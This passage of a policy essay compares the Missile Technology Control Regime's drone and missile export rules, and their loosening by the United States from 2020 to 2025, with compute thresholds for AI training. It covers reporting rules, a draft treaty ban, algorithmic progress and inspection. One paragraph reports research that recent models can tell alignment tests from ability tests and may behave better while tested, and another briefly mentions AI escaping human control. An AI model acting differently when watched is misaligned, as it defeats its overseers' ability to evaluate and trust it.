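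His reading fits the text of the Guidelines, which allow exceptions. It fits the phrase "rare occasions" less well, because the policy lifted the presumption of denial for an entire class of aircraft before any buyer had applied. The courtroom comparison has the same weakness, since a court hears the evidence in each case. Officials would still review every sale, but they would no longer start out expecting to refuse it.

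Ford also argued more generally that rules based on fixed technical figures become outdated. He preferred the State Department's approach to cyberspace, where it tried to define irresponsible conduct by its effects and avoided naming particular tools. The drone case supports his argument, but his remedy was to add another fixed figure, 800 km/h, which the United States abandoned as the dividing line five years later.

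Vann Van Diepen, who had led American work on the regime, warned in February 2018 that if partners relaxed the rules for drones because armies now used them in ordinary war, they could use the same argument for ballistic and cruise missiles with conventional warheads. Members of Congress and arms control experts criticised the 2020 decision, though Brockmann and colleagues describe the international response as muted. President Biden kept the policy.

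### The changes of 2025

Biden made a broader exception at the end of his term. In a January 2025 memorandum, he directed American agencies to be more flexible about exports of Category I missiles, drones and space launch vehicles to certain partners with strong export controls. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the United States would still not help countries outside the regime acquire Category I military missiles. It would also not transfer complete production facilities, meaning those with everything needed to make a Category I system independently. That wording could allow transfers of partial facilities.

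Vaddi and Craft defend the memorandum as a way of preventing nuclear proliferation. They argue that some allies who doubt American protection might consider building nuclear weapons, but would feel less need to if they had enough long-range conventional missiles. The regime's founders assumed the opposite, that a long-range missile is a step towards a nuclear weapon. The argument is plausible for an ally such as Japan, but it depends on the ally remaining friendly for as long as it keeps the missiles. Vaddi and Craft also say that the old policy had discouraged American companies from even applying for licences, and that South Korea had turned to Russia for help with its space launcher.

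On 15 September 2025 the second Trump administration announced that it would review drone exports the way it reviews exports of piloted fighters. This went beyond the 2020 policy by including fast drones and by no longer treating drones as missiles, although the regime's annex lists them. Ford had argued that the presumption of denial could be overcome, but under the new policy the presumption no longer applied.

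The government was open about its commercial motives. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* quotes a State Department note to Congress about "opening new markets for the U.S." DroneXL (2025) reported that an American official wanted the United States to become the "premier drone provider" instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China. According to The New Arab's *Trump to reinterpret 1987 missile treaty to sell heavy attack drones abroad*, the government timed the change to help companies that were developing jet-powered drones to fly alongside piloted fighters. Many of these drones would have been too fast for the 2020 exemption.

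Officials would still examine each buyer's human rights record, its ability to protect the technology, and the sale's effects on the region. But these are the ordinary tests for selling weapons, and they do not begin with a presumption against the sale.

Saudi Arabia had asked for more than 100 MQ-9s that spring. Stone and Catchpole reported in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* that the new policy cleared the way for the sale, which could form part of a $142 billion arms package. The UAE and countries in eastern Europe also stood to benefit. Saudi Arabia does not belong to the regime, and in 2021 Biden had restricted arms sales to it because of its air campaign in Yemen.

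The Reaper's manufacturer, General Atomics, confirmed talks with Saudi Arabia about up to 130 MQ-9Bs, a newer model, and up to 200 of the jet-powered drones, according to Army Recognition. The company said an order of this size would allow manufacturing and assembly inside the kingdom. Local assembly would not necessarily involve a complete factory. But unless drones no longer count as Category I items, it would bring the United States close to exporting Category I production facilities, the only transfer the Guidelines prohibit absolutely.

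In September 2026 the State Department approved the possible sale of F-35 fighters to Saudi Arabia, according to Reuters' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026). The F-35 is a stealthy supersonic aircraft, and the United States has equipped its own F-35As to carry nuclear bombs. The regime does not cover it because it has a pilot. A government willing to sell F-35s to Saudi Arabia could hardly claim that the much slower MQ-9 was too dangerous. Much of the dispute follows from the founders' decision in 1987 to leave out piloted aircraft.

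### Consensus and the war between two partners

The United States could act alone on its own exports, but changing the common rules requires consensus, which had become hard to reach long before the war in Ukraine. Russia has refused to admit any more members of the European Union or NATO since Bulgaria joined in 2004, although at least nine EU countries have applied. Turkey blocks Cyprus's admission because of their dispute over the island's north. In 2018–19, while the United States was pressing its drone proposal, no partner volunteered to chair the regime, so there was nobody to host a plenary.

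Technical disagreement also slows additions to the annex. To add a new technology, partners need a measurable feature that separates dangerous items from harmless ones. New technologies often have no agreed standards, and states with a leading industry may be reluctant to reveal what it can do. Delegates told Brockmann and colleagues that most failed proposals had failed for various reasons, not only tensions with Russia.

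Russia's invasion of Ukraine, another partner, in February 2022 made cooperation within the regime harder. Russia held the chair at the time. Ryabkov (2021), in *Address by Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs of the Russian Federation*, had welcomed the other partners to a plenary in Sochi the previous October, at the start of Russia's year as chair. After the invasion, the partners cancelled their policy meeting in April 2022, and many refused to take part in visits to non-members under a Russian chair. Western governments banned the export to Russia of everything on the regime's list. Russia had helped write that list and could still veto changes to it.

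The technical work continued. At Montreux in October 2022 the partners adopted several updates to the annex, along with an anniversary message in which the MTCR called its rules an "international best practice benchmark". They issued another edition of the annex in 2024. In December 2025 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime's counterpart for conventional arms, said that its experts had stayed in informal contact with the MTCR's experts about control lists. Engineers from governments hostile to one another could apparently still agree on component specifications. But the partners made no comparable progress on the basic limits or the treatment of drones, which are political questions.

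States can avoid the membership deadlock by becoming adherents, which requires no one's consent. Cyprus has done so, and NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* lists Israel, Romania and Slovakia among countries that follow the rules less formally. Adherents promise to accept future changes to the rules but have no vote on them. Adherence therefore helps spread the regime's rules but does not help the partners revise them.

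### Scrap the limit or repair it

Tom Karako, who directs the Missile Defense Project at CSIS, argues that the limit now mainly harms the countries that observe it. In the 1980s, long-range missiles were too inaccurate to make much military sense without nuclear warheads, so a missile programme was a good sign of nuclear ambitions. Precise guidance has since made conventional missiles useful to almost every army. American refusals encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build up their own drone and missile industries, and China sells drones with fewer conditions on their use.

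Karako would replace the presumption of denial with a presumption of approval for close allies. He would keep the regime's list and the no-undercut policy for exports to countries of concern. If the other partners did not accept this, he would have the United States leave the regime behind. He compares the regime to a 1907 declaration against dropping bombs from balloons, which aeroplanes soon made irrelevant and the United States has never formally left. A bill in Congress would end the presumption of denial for NATO members, other major allies and the Five Eyes intelligence partners.

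His diagnosis is persuasive on precision and on the number of suppliers, but some of his evidence is weaker. He blames the regime's restrictions for Ukraine having Turkish Bayraktar drones rather than American ones in February 2022. But the Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kg, and an American drone of that size would have been a Category II item, with no presumption of denial. The United States was cautious about selling armed drones because of its own policy as well as its obligations to the regime. South Korea's missile industry developed under separate limits that the United States had imposed before the regime existed.

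Brockmann and colleagues want to repair the regime instead. They value its common list, which countries outside the regime also use, and its meetings, where officials share intelligence about smuggling, both of which an alliance of Western suppliers would struggle to replace. They suggest that partners add new items to the annex for a fixed period and let any government opt out. They also want the regime to publish its internal guidance on export controls and to stress that it aims to limit missiles and drones able to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These proposals are modest, but Russia would still have to agree to any change in the decision-making rules, and none of the proposals would settle the argument over drones.

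Critics fear that other exporters will copy the United States in reinterpreting the rules unilaterally. Sokolski predicted in 2002 that Russia would defend its missile exports by saying they were no worse than American sales of drones and missile defences. Vaddi and Craft reply that the January 2025 memorandum favours close allies and rewards countries that improve their export controls. That argument is harder to apply to the September decision, which relaxed the rules for a type of weapon and made possible a large sale outside the regime.

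Van Diepen's warning has partly come true in American policy. The United States first made an exception in 2020 for slow drones, which few people thought could deliver a nuclear weapon. By January 2025 it was willing to consider more exports of Category I missiles to favoured partners, and Karako wants it to then help allies such as Japan and Australia build factories for these missiles.

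## Compute thresholds for AI, 2023 to 2026

Compute thresholds for AI date only from 2023, and the United States has already revoked one and dropped another. The missile limits had been in use for more than thirty years before the United States began to loosen them.

### Reporting duties and an export rule

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training an AI model. Developers that exceeded it had to tell the government about the training run and share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The drafters evidently thought that the danger of a training run depended on the data as well as the amount of computation. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

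The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", which the developer must assess and reduce. The developer may try to rebut the presumption. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, returns to a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and requires developers to report serious safety incidents. According to *Notes*, a series of research updates from the AI evaluator METR, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 also cover developers of the most advanced models.

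In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, extended export controls from chips to the weights of models trained above the same 10²⁶-operation threshold. Trusted allies got easier access, countries of concern faced refusal, and most others received quotas of computing power. The rule exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, because foreign buyers could already download something as good. The threshold could therefore rise as open-weight models improved.

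The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that the reversal was easy because officials had never defined the harm they wanted to prevent. Without such a definition, nobody had to show that dropping the rule was safe, and the debate became a negotiation over competitiveness. In December 2025 the administration also allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

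Their explanation is only partly convincing. The missile regime clearly defines the harm it is meant to prevent, yet the same administration relaxed its drone rules in September 2025 to win sales. Defining the harm gives critics a standard for judging such a decision, but it cannot stop a government from making it.

### From a trigger to a prohibition

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. It would also ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP, and it defines post-training to include any further training of a model that predates the agreement. This second limit is necessary because many existing models were trained with more compute than the first limit allows, and the weights of some are public.

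Developers would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP before starting it, hand over the training code and an estimate of the total computation, and let officials examine the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list.

The post-training limit would allow ordinary fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model with a small amount of extra data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that would be less than 3 × 10²² FLOP. A run of that size might need approval, but it would be well below the threshold for the ban.

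A limit also needs rules for measurement, as the MTCR partners discovered with the range of cruise missiles. The Institute for Law & AI notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run (the first large training run of the finished model) and leave out test runs and post-training. The EU counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data.

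Scher and colleagues also address a gap involving arithmetic precision. Chips can do more operations per second when they use shorter, less precise numbers. The draft therefore counts either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot perform more operations under the limit by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

Other proposals put the ban much higher. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and proposals by Miotti and by Aguirre would ban those above 10²⁷. The last two would also limit processing speed, which restricts how quickly anyone could complete an illegal run. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than three years at Miotti's maximum of 10¹⁹ operations per second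 and almost four months at Aguirre's 10²⁰.

### What the figures rest on

The highest threshold in these bans is a thousand times the lowest, whereas the top of the warhead estimate behind the missile regime's payload limit was little more than twice the bottom. The thresholds differ partly because some authors want to stop AI development near its present level and others want to leave room for further progress. The spread also shows that they have no measurement that would lead them to the same number.

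The legal thresholds have no firmer basis. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model when the American order appeared, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The order's threshold was five times that amount, and the European threshold was half of it. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, which ties the law to the state of the industry rather than to a known level of danger.

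Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP because they expected models below it to be safe with the methods of mid-2025, and because it left some margin for better methods. They chose 10²² FLOP partly for a practical reason. They estimate that 16 H100 chips, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so a hobbyist would not exceed that limit by accident. This assumes the chips run at their full rated speed. At a more realistic 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, they would take two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and almost four years to reach 10²⁴.

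Experience with smaller models gives some guidance, but abilities do not always grow smoothly with training compute. The Institute for Law & AI describes early versions of GPT-3 that scored close to zero on simple arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. But a regulator might care whether the answer is correct, in which case the jump would matter even if the underlying improvement was gradual.

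| Model | Estimated training compute | Compared with a 10²⁴ limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | One five-hundredth |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 times |
| gpt-oss-120b | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 times |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 20 times |

Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. In 1987 the Scud was the only widely available missile over the regime's limits. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore begin with far more existing systems above its limit than the missile regime did. The table includes three such models with published weights.

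The draft cites arms agreements that also set limits below what states already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of large warships, whereas the proposed training limit would leave existing models in use. The draft's other numerical precedent, the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, resembles the proposed limit more closely in one respect, because it restricted what each state did on its own territory.

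Outsiders can estimate training compute only roughly. Scher and colleagues had confident figures for only some models because developers publish so little. Even less information is available about post-training. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, says there is not enough public data to work out a reliable trend. The draft tries to solve this by putting inspectors inside the data centre before the run begins. They could check the count fairly easily, but only for runs that a developer declared or someone else discovered.

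### The worked example of algorithmic progress

Even an accurate count loses its meaning over time, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation. Researchers describe this algorithmic progress with "effective compute", the amount of training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a 10²⁴ FLOP run made t years from now will do the work of

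10²⁴ × gᵗ FLOP

with today's methods. At threefold progress, five years multiply the value of the run by 3⁵, or 243. A developer that obeyed the limit could then train a model that would now take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twelve times the amount used for GPT-4 and more than the reporting line in Biden's order. At sixtyfold progress, the same change takes ln 243 ÷ ln 60 years, which is about 16 months.

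| Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of a 10²⁴ run after one year, in today's FLOP | Time until it is worth 2.4 × 10²⁶ | Limit needed after two years to hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 years | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 3× | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5 years | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 10× | 10²⁵ | 2.4 years | 10²² |
| 60× | 6 × 10²⁵ | 16 months | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

The last column also has consequences for inspection. After two years of threefold annual progress, 16 unmonitored H100s would need a little over five months to train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ operations today. After two years of tenfold annual progress, they would need two weeks. A regulator would therefore have to lower both the training limit and the number of chips that people could keep unmonitored. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that limits on computation would probably become unworkable if a single consumer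 graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

The threefold estimate covers only pre-training and comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it with two others from 2025: a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold estimate by Gundlach and colleagues.

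The sixtyfold estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each level of ability, the author found the models that had reached it with the least computation so far and measured how fast that minimum fell. The weighted average was about 60× a year and the median was 16×. The author forecast about 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance of a figure between 2× and 200×.

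Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. It urges caution about methods like MIRI's because each line may rest on only a few models. Some lines in earlier work implied gains of 30,000× a year. Developers can also train models to do well on particular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

Scher and colleagues based their limit on the methods available around August 2025. By December 2026, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be equivalent to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with those earlier methods if efficiency improved threefold a year, and to about 2 × 10²⁵ if it improved tenfold. The tenfold rate is Epoch AI's best guess, and at that rate the draft's limit has become about twenty times looser.

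A training limit might slow this erosion, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind current language models, gave a 6.3-fold gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 26-fold gain at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the measured progress came from using such improvements at larger scales, holding the scale fixed would remove part of that progress. Similarly, in the model used in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of AI's "time horizon", the length of task that it can complete. Both findings need testing at larger scales, since the transformer experiment went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP.

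Better data may reduce the computation needed for training more than better algorithms do. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Data improvements cut the computation needed by a factor of 12, and changes to the models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, efficiency improved by only about 1.9× a year. However, the largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the proposed limit.

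The research ban in Scher and colleagues' draft would cover the selection and generation of data, so it at least addresses the larger source of progress. But a developer can prepare better data without a large cluster of chips, which would make violations hard to notice. A developer can also use an existing model for distillation, which means training a smaller model on its outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and used 3% as much training compute. The draft lets people keep using existing large models, so developers could distill from them unless inspectors could also prevent that.

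### Pre-training, post-training and inference in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pre-training loss of 13 models released since 2022. Loss, or log-perplexity, is a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen, so a lower loss means better pre-training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

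Loss falls with more computation as well as with better methods, but only better methods would weaken a compute threshold. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that the jump came when OpenAI, after failing for two years to make its pre-training runs larger, solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If this is right, a FLOP limit would have stopped part of the improvement, and the new pace is unlikely to last. Outsiders would need to know each model's training compute to settle the matter.

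The same data show that developers can achieve a lot without better pre-training. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pre-training loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability, and also attributed it to reasoning models.

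Anthropic's data support the same conclusion. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of Kaplan's article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than both but scored 137, between the two.

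A well-drafted FLOP limit would count the computation used for reinforcement learning towards the total. California and the EU count post-training, and the draft agreement has a separate limit for it. A threshold that counted only pre-training would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

Inference is harder to include in a compute threshold. A user can run a model longer on a problem, or generate many answers and choose the best, without changing its weights. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing training thresholds and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. It suggests that an ability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might require only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more compute at inference. This hundredfold reduction is an illustration rather than a measurement, but it equals the gap between the thresholds for American reporting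 and the proposed ban.

Barnett's partial answer is that if dangerous performance takes a great deal of inference, it may be possible only in large data centres that inspectors already monitor. Such monitoring would help against someone running one model for weeks on a difficult problem. But training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips while running the finished model takes only a few, so monitoring would not help once a model was dangerous in ordinary use.

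### The dispute over compute as a proxy

The best case for compute thresholds is as a first filter. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that regulators should use compute to identify models that deserve a closer look, then base their requirements on what those models can do. The Institute for Law & AI takes the same view, partly because large runs are so expensive that a threshold spares universities and small companies. The institute also recommends a procedure for updating the threshold.

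A compute threshold works as a filter for testing because its mistakes do fairly little harm. A harmless model above the threshold has to undergo some tests, and the regulator can examine a worrying model below it by other means. Under a ban, the developer of the harmless model is not allowed to train it, while a dangerous model below the threshold could spread before anyone examines it. Evidence that compute is good enough for choosing which models to test is therefore weaker support for using it to decide which models to ban.

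*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher who rejects fixed thresholds even as triggers. She considers them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Developers can already stay below a threshold while improving a model through inference or reusing parts of older models.

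Gupta and Reddie object that AI does not have to be large to be dangerous. The Ukrainian military uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware about 14 times less powerful than an H200. Researchers in China have created a dataset for recognising radar and missile parts on American and allied warships. A model trained on it with far less than 10²⁴ FLOP could help a weapon find its target.

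Gupta and Reddie would instead classify an AI system as a weapon if someone intentionally uses it to do harm or if it could do harm immediately. A model that needs only trivial modification to become harmful would count, but a crop-monitoring model that needs substantial retraining to recognise military targets would not. Governments make similar judgements when they apply the missile regime's trade-off rule and its test of intent. Gupta and Reddie would support their judgements with regularly updated tests of what AI systems can do.

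Their examples are a serious objection to export rules meant to keep military AI from rivals. The examples matter less to Scher and colleagues, who want to prevent a general-purpose system that could outthink humans in every field, because a small targeting model is unlikely to become one. Like Belfield, Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a system's abilities directly, but they accept compute as a substitute because developers can estimate it in advance.

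A limit based on tests would usually apply after the model existed, and Barnett doubts that a state could ever prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single disk. Some tests are also becoming less trustworthy. In November 2026 METR's researchers reported that recent models could increasingly distinguish tests of alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) from tests of ability. A model that recognises an alignment test might behave better during it than in normal use.

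When Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss data, he proposed using loss as a measure between compute and ability. Developers would agree on common limits based partly on loss, and would not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects improvements in methods and data, so these improvements would not weaken a loss limit the way they weaken a FLOP limit. But loss omits reinforcement learning. It also depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into units, so it is hard to compare between companies. Kaplan supports shared measures but thinks loss is not enough to base a limit on. According to oaoage, he also warns that such a limit could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

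### Changing the number

Each of the main AI thresholds came with some way to revise it. Biden's order let the Commerce Department replace the 10²⁶ figure. The European Commission can amend the 10²⁵ threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware, after which the European Parliament and the member governments have three months to object. California's technology department is to recommend changes every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. These procedures may be quick enough for a reporting rule. But if algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, the effective compute allowed under a fixed limit doubles every seven and a half months, and if it improves tenfold, every three and a half.

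Scher and colleagues propose a faster process, in which the director-general of a technical body could lower a threshold immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. Thirty days is short enough to be useful, since methods would improve by about 9% in that time if they were improving threefold a year, and by 40% if sixtyfold. The technical body would learn of such progress partly by monitoring training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

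Two governments should find it easier to agree than the missile regime's 35 partners, but disagreement would do more harm. When the partners cannot agree, the limits stay at 300 km and 500 kg, which still cover roughly the same missiles. If the United States and China could not agree on a new training limit, the old one would permit more capable models every month. Each reduction would also forbid previously legal training runs, and the developers planning them would lobby against it. The Diffusion Rule's threshold was easier to adjust because it was designed to rise, as industry wanted.

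Negotiators could instead write the reductions into the agreement, so that the limit fell by a set factor every year unless both governments voted to stop it. If they deadlocked, the limit would keep falling. The factor would be hard to choose because Epoch AI's 80% range for yearly progress runs from 2× to 50×. A schedule based on threefold progress could fall far behind within a year, while one based on fiftyfold progress could soon forbid training that posed no danger.

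## Civilian AI under a training limit

Any limit low enough to stop dangerous AI models would also stop some harmless ones. The missile regime's partners faced a similar problem with space launchers. At different times they refused to sell launcher technology whatever its purpose, offered to launch other countries' satellites, and supplied the technology to governments they trusted. Governments that set a training limit could similarly apply one ceiling to everyone, give states access to existing models without the means to train new ones, or license some large training runs.

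### Why some technologies are easier to limit

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain why states have managed to limit some weapons with civilian counterparts but not others. An arms control agreement has to let each state see enough to catch cheating, but inspections may expose military and commercial secrets. How badly these two needs conflict depends on the technology.

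One factor is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how engineers develop it, how its owners deploy it and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. When military and civilian activity look alike, states need closer inspections. The other factor is integration, or how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. An inspector checking one use of a widespread technology can learn about many others.

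Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some, such as drones and cyber weapons, were widely used and had military uses that were hard to tell from civilian ones. States failed to agree on limits for almost all of these. The exception was biological weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention had serious verification problems. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces, and most states have accepted inspections.

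Long-range rockets became easier to limit over time. When the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union kept its missiles in underground silos, while its space launchers stood on well-known pads above ground. The two governments then agreed to limit missiles without inspections.

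Despite this history, the missile regime's view that launchers and missiles are virtually identical may still hold for export officials. A satellite photographs missiles after a country has deployed them, but an official has to judge a rocket stage years earlier, when it could still go into either. This problem is worse for AI training. A hospital's model and an army's model may be trained on the same chips, with the same methods and much of the same data, and a user can switch a finished model from one purpose to another by typing different instructions.

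| Technology | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely is it used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range rockets before about 1970 | With difficulty | Narrowly | The missile freeze failed |
| Long-range rockets after about 1970 | Easily | Narrowly | Limits, at first without inspections |
| Nuclear technology | With difficulty | Narrowly | A treaty with inspections |
| Satellites after about 1970 | With difficulty | Widely | No limits on anti-satellite weapons |
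| AI models | With difficulty | Widely | No limits so far |

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to combine both difficulties, and they conclude that attempts to control its military uses will fail. Their cases do not test this directly because they exclude technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors, and much military AI is of that kind.

A compute threshold also avoids part of the problem they describe. Inspectors would need to know how much computation a developer had used, but not what the model was for. Large training runs are also much rarer than AI models, and Belfield thought regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the biggest companies. In both respects, a limit on training looks more like nuclear inspection than an attempt to ban military AI.

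Inspections would still put secrets at risk, because the inspectors would be examining some of the most valuable commercial software in the world. In 1967, West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage, though they also saw that inspections would assure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. Those inspections threatened only one industry's secrets, while the code and data behind a general-purpose model could reveal far more, especially if the developer also worked for its country's armed forces.

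### One ceiling for every purpose

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would permit and even encourage research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, new materials and climate modelling, as long as it did not advance general abilities. But without an exemption, the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling would stop developers from training new large general-purpose assistants, including ones for languages that today's models handle badly, and any scientific model that needed more compute than that.

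The draft would also ban research on better AI chips and new ways to make them. Factories use some of the same processes for smartphone chips, so the ban might slow progress in ordinary electronics too. The greatest loss would probably be the benefits of models that nobody had built. No one can estimate the value of a future AI system's medical discoveries the way Chow could estimate what a launcher industry would cost Brazil.

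In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn argue that this kind of control is wrong for AI. They criticise the comparison with nuclear weapons, but much of their argument also applies to missiles. AI has uses in almost every industry, most of them unrelated to weapons, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology is the bomb. Non-proliferation also requires an ingredient that suppliers can withhold, such as enriched uranium. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have reportedly taken many of them to China, and Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own. Horowitz and Kahn would rather govern AI through standards and existing regulators, on the model of the US Food and Drug Administration or the International Civil Aviation Organization.

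Supporters of a ceiling can reasonably argue that inspectors would not have to decide whether a model was for medicine or war, just as officials applying Category I do not have to decide whether a rocket will carry a satellite or a warhead. But the ceiling would then stop valuable work too. The missile regime could ignore a rocket's purpose because few countries needed their own launcher and most could buy a launch. A training ceiling would affect many more people, and they would ask for exemptions. To grant exemptions for good purposes, officials would have to judge what each model was for, which the ceiling was supposed to make unnecessary.

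Belfield offers some evidence against Horowitz and Kahn on chips. Each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. This shows that governments could restrict chips now, but Horowitz and Kahn mainly worry about how long governments will be able to do so.

The two sides disagree most about superintelligence. Horowitz and Kahn say that a country gains a decisive advantage from its first nuclear weapon, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception, but call it an "ambiguous and unproven concept". For Scher and colleagues, superintelligence is the reason to have a ceiling. People who think that one more large training run could end in catastrophe will accept the loss of so many civilian benefits, but those who expect only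 gradual improvement will see little reason to do so.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI rather than the technology itself. They admit that other governments could then respond only after the damage was done. Responding afterwards may be tolerable for a cyberattack, but it would be no use against an AI system that escaped human control.

### Access to models without the means to train them

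Running a model that someone else has trained is the AI counterpart of using a launch service. The draft agreement would let member states run existing models on their own chips under monitoring. Countries outside the agreement could rent remote access to monitored chips, although Scher and colleagues say members could stop this too.

Many governments would give up little by accepting such an arrangement. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the vast majority of countries cannot train or host the most advanced models. The paper sorts countries into a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips only for inference, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. Countries in the last group already rely on foreign companies' data centres for access to AI.

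Such a country would still lack the weights of the best models, and the draft gives it no right to them. Its officials would have to send confidential questions to a foreign company, and its engineers could adapt the model only as far as that company allowed. Above all, the supplier or the supplier's government could end the service.

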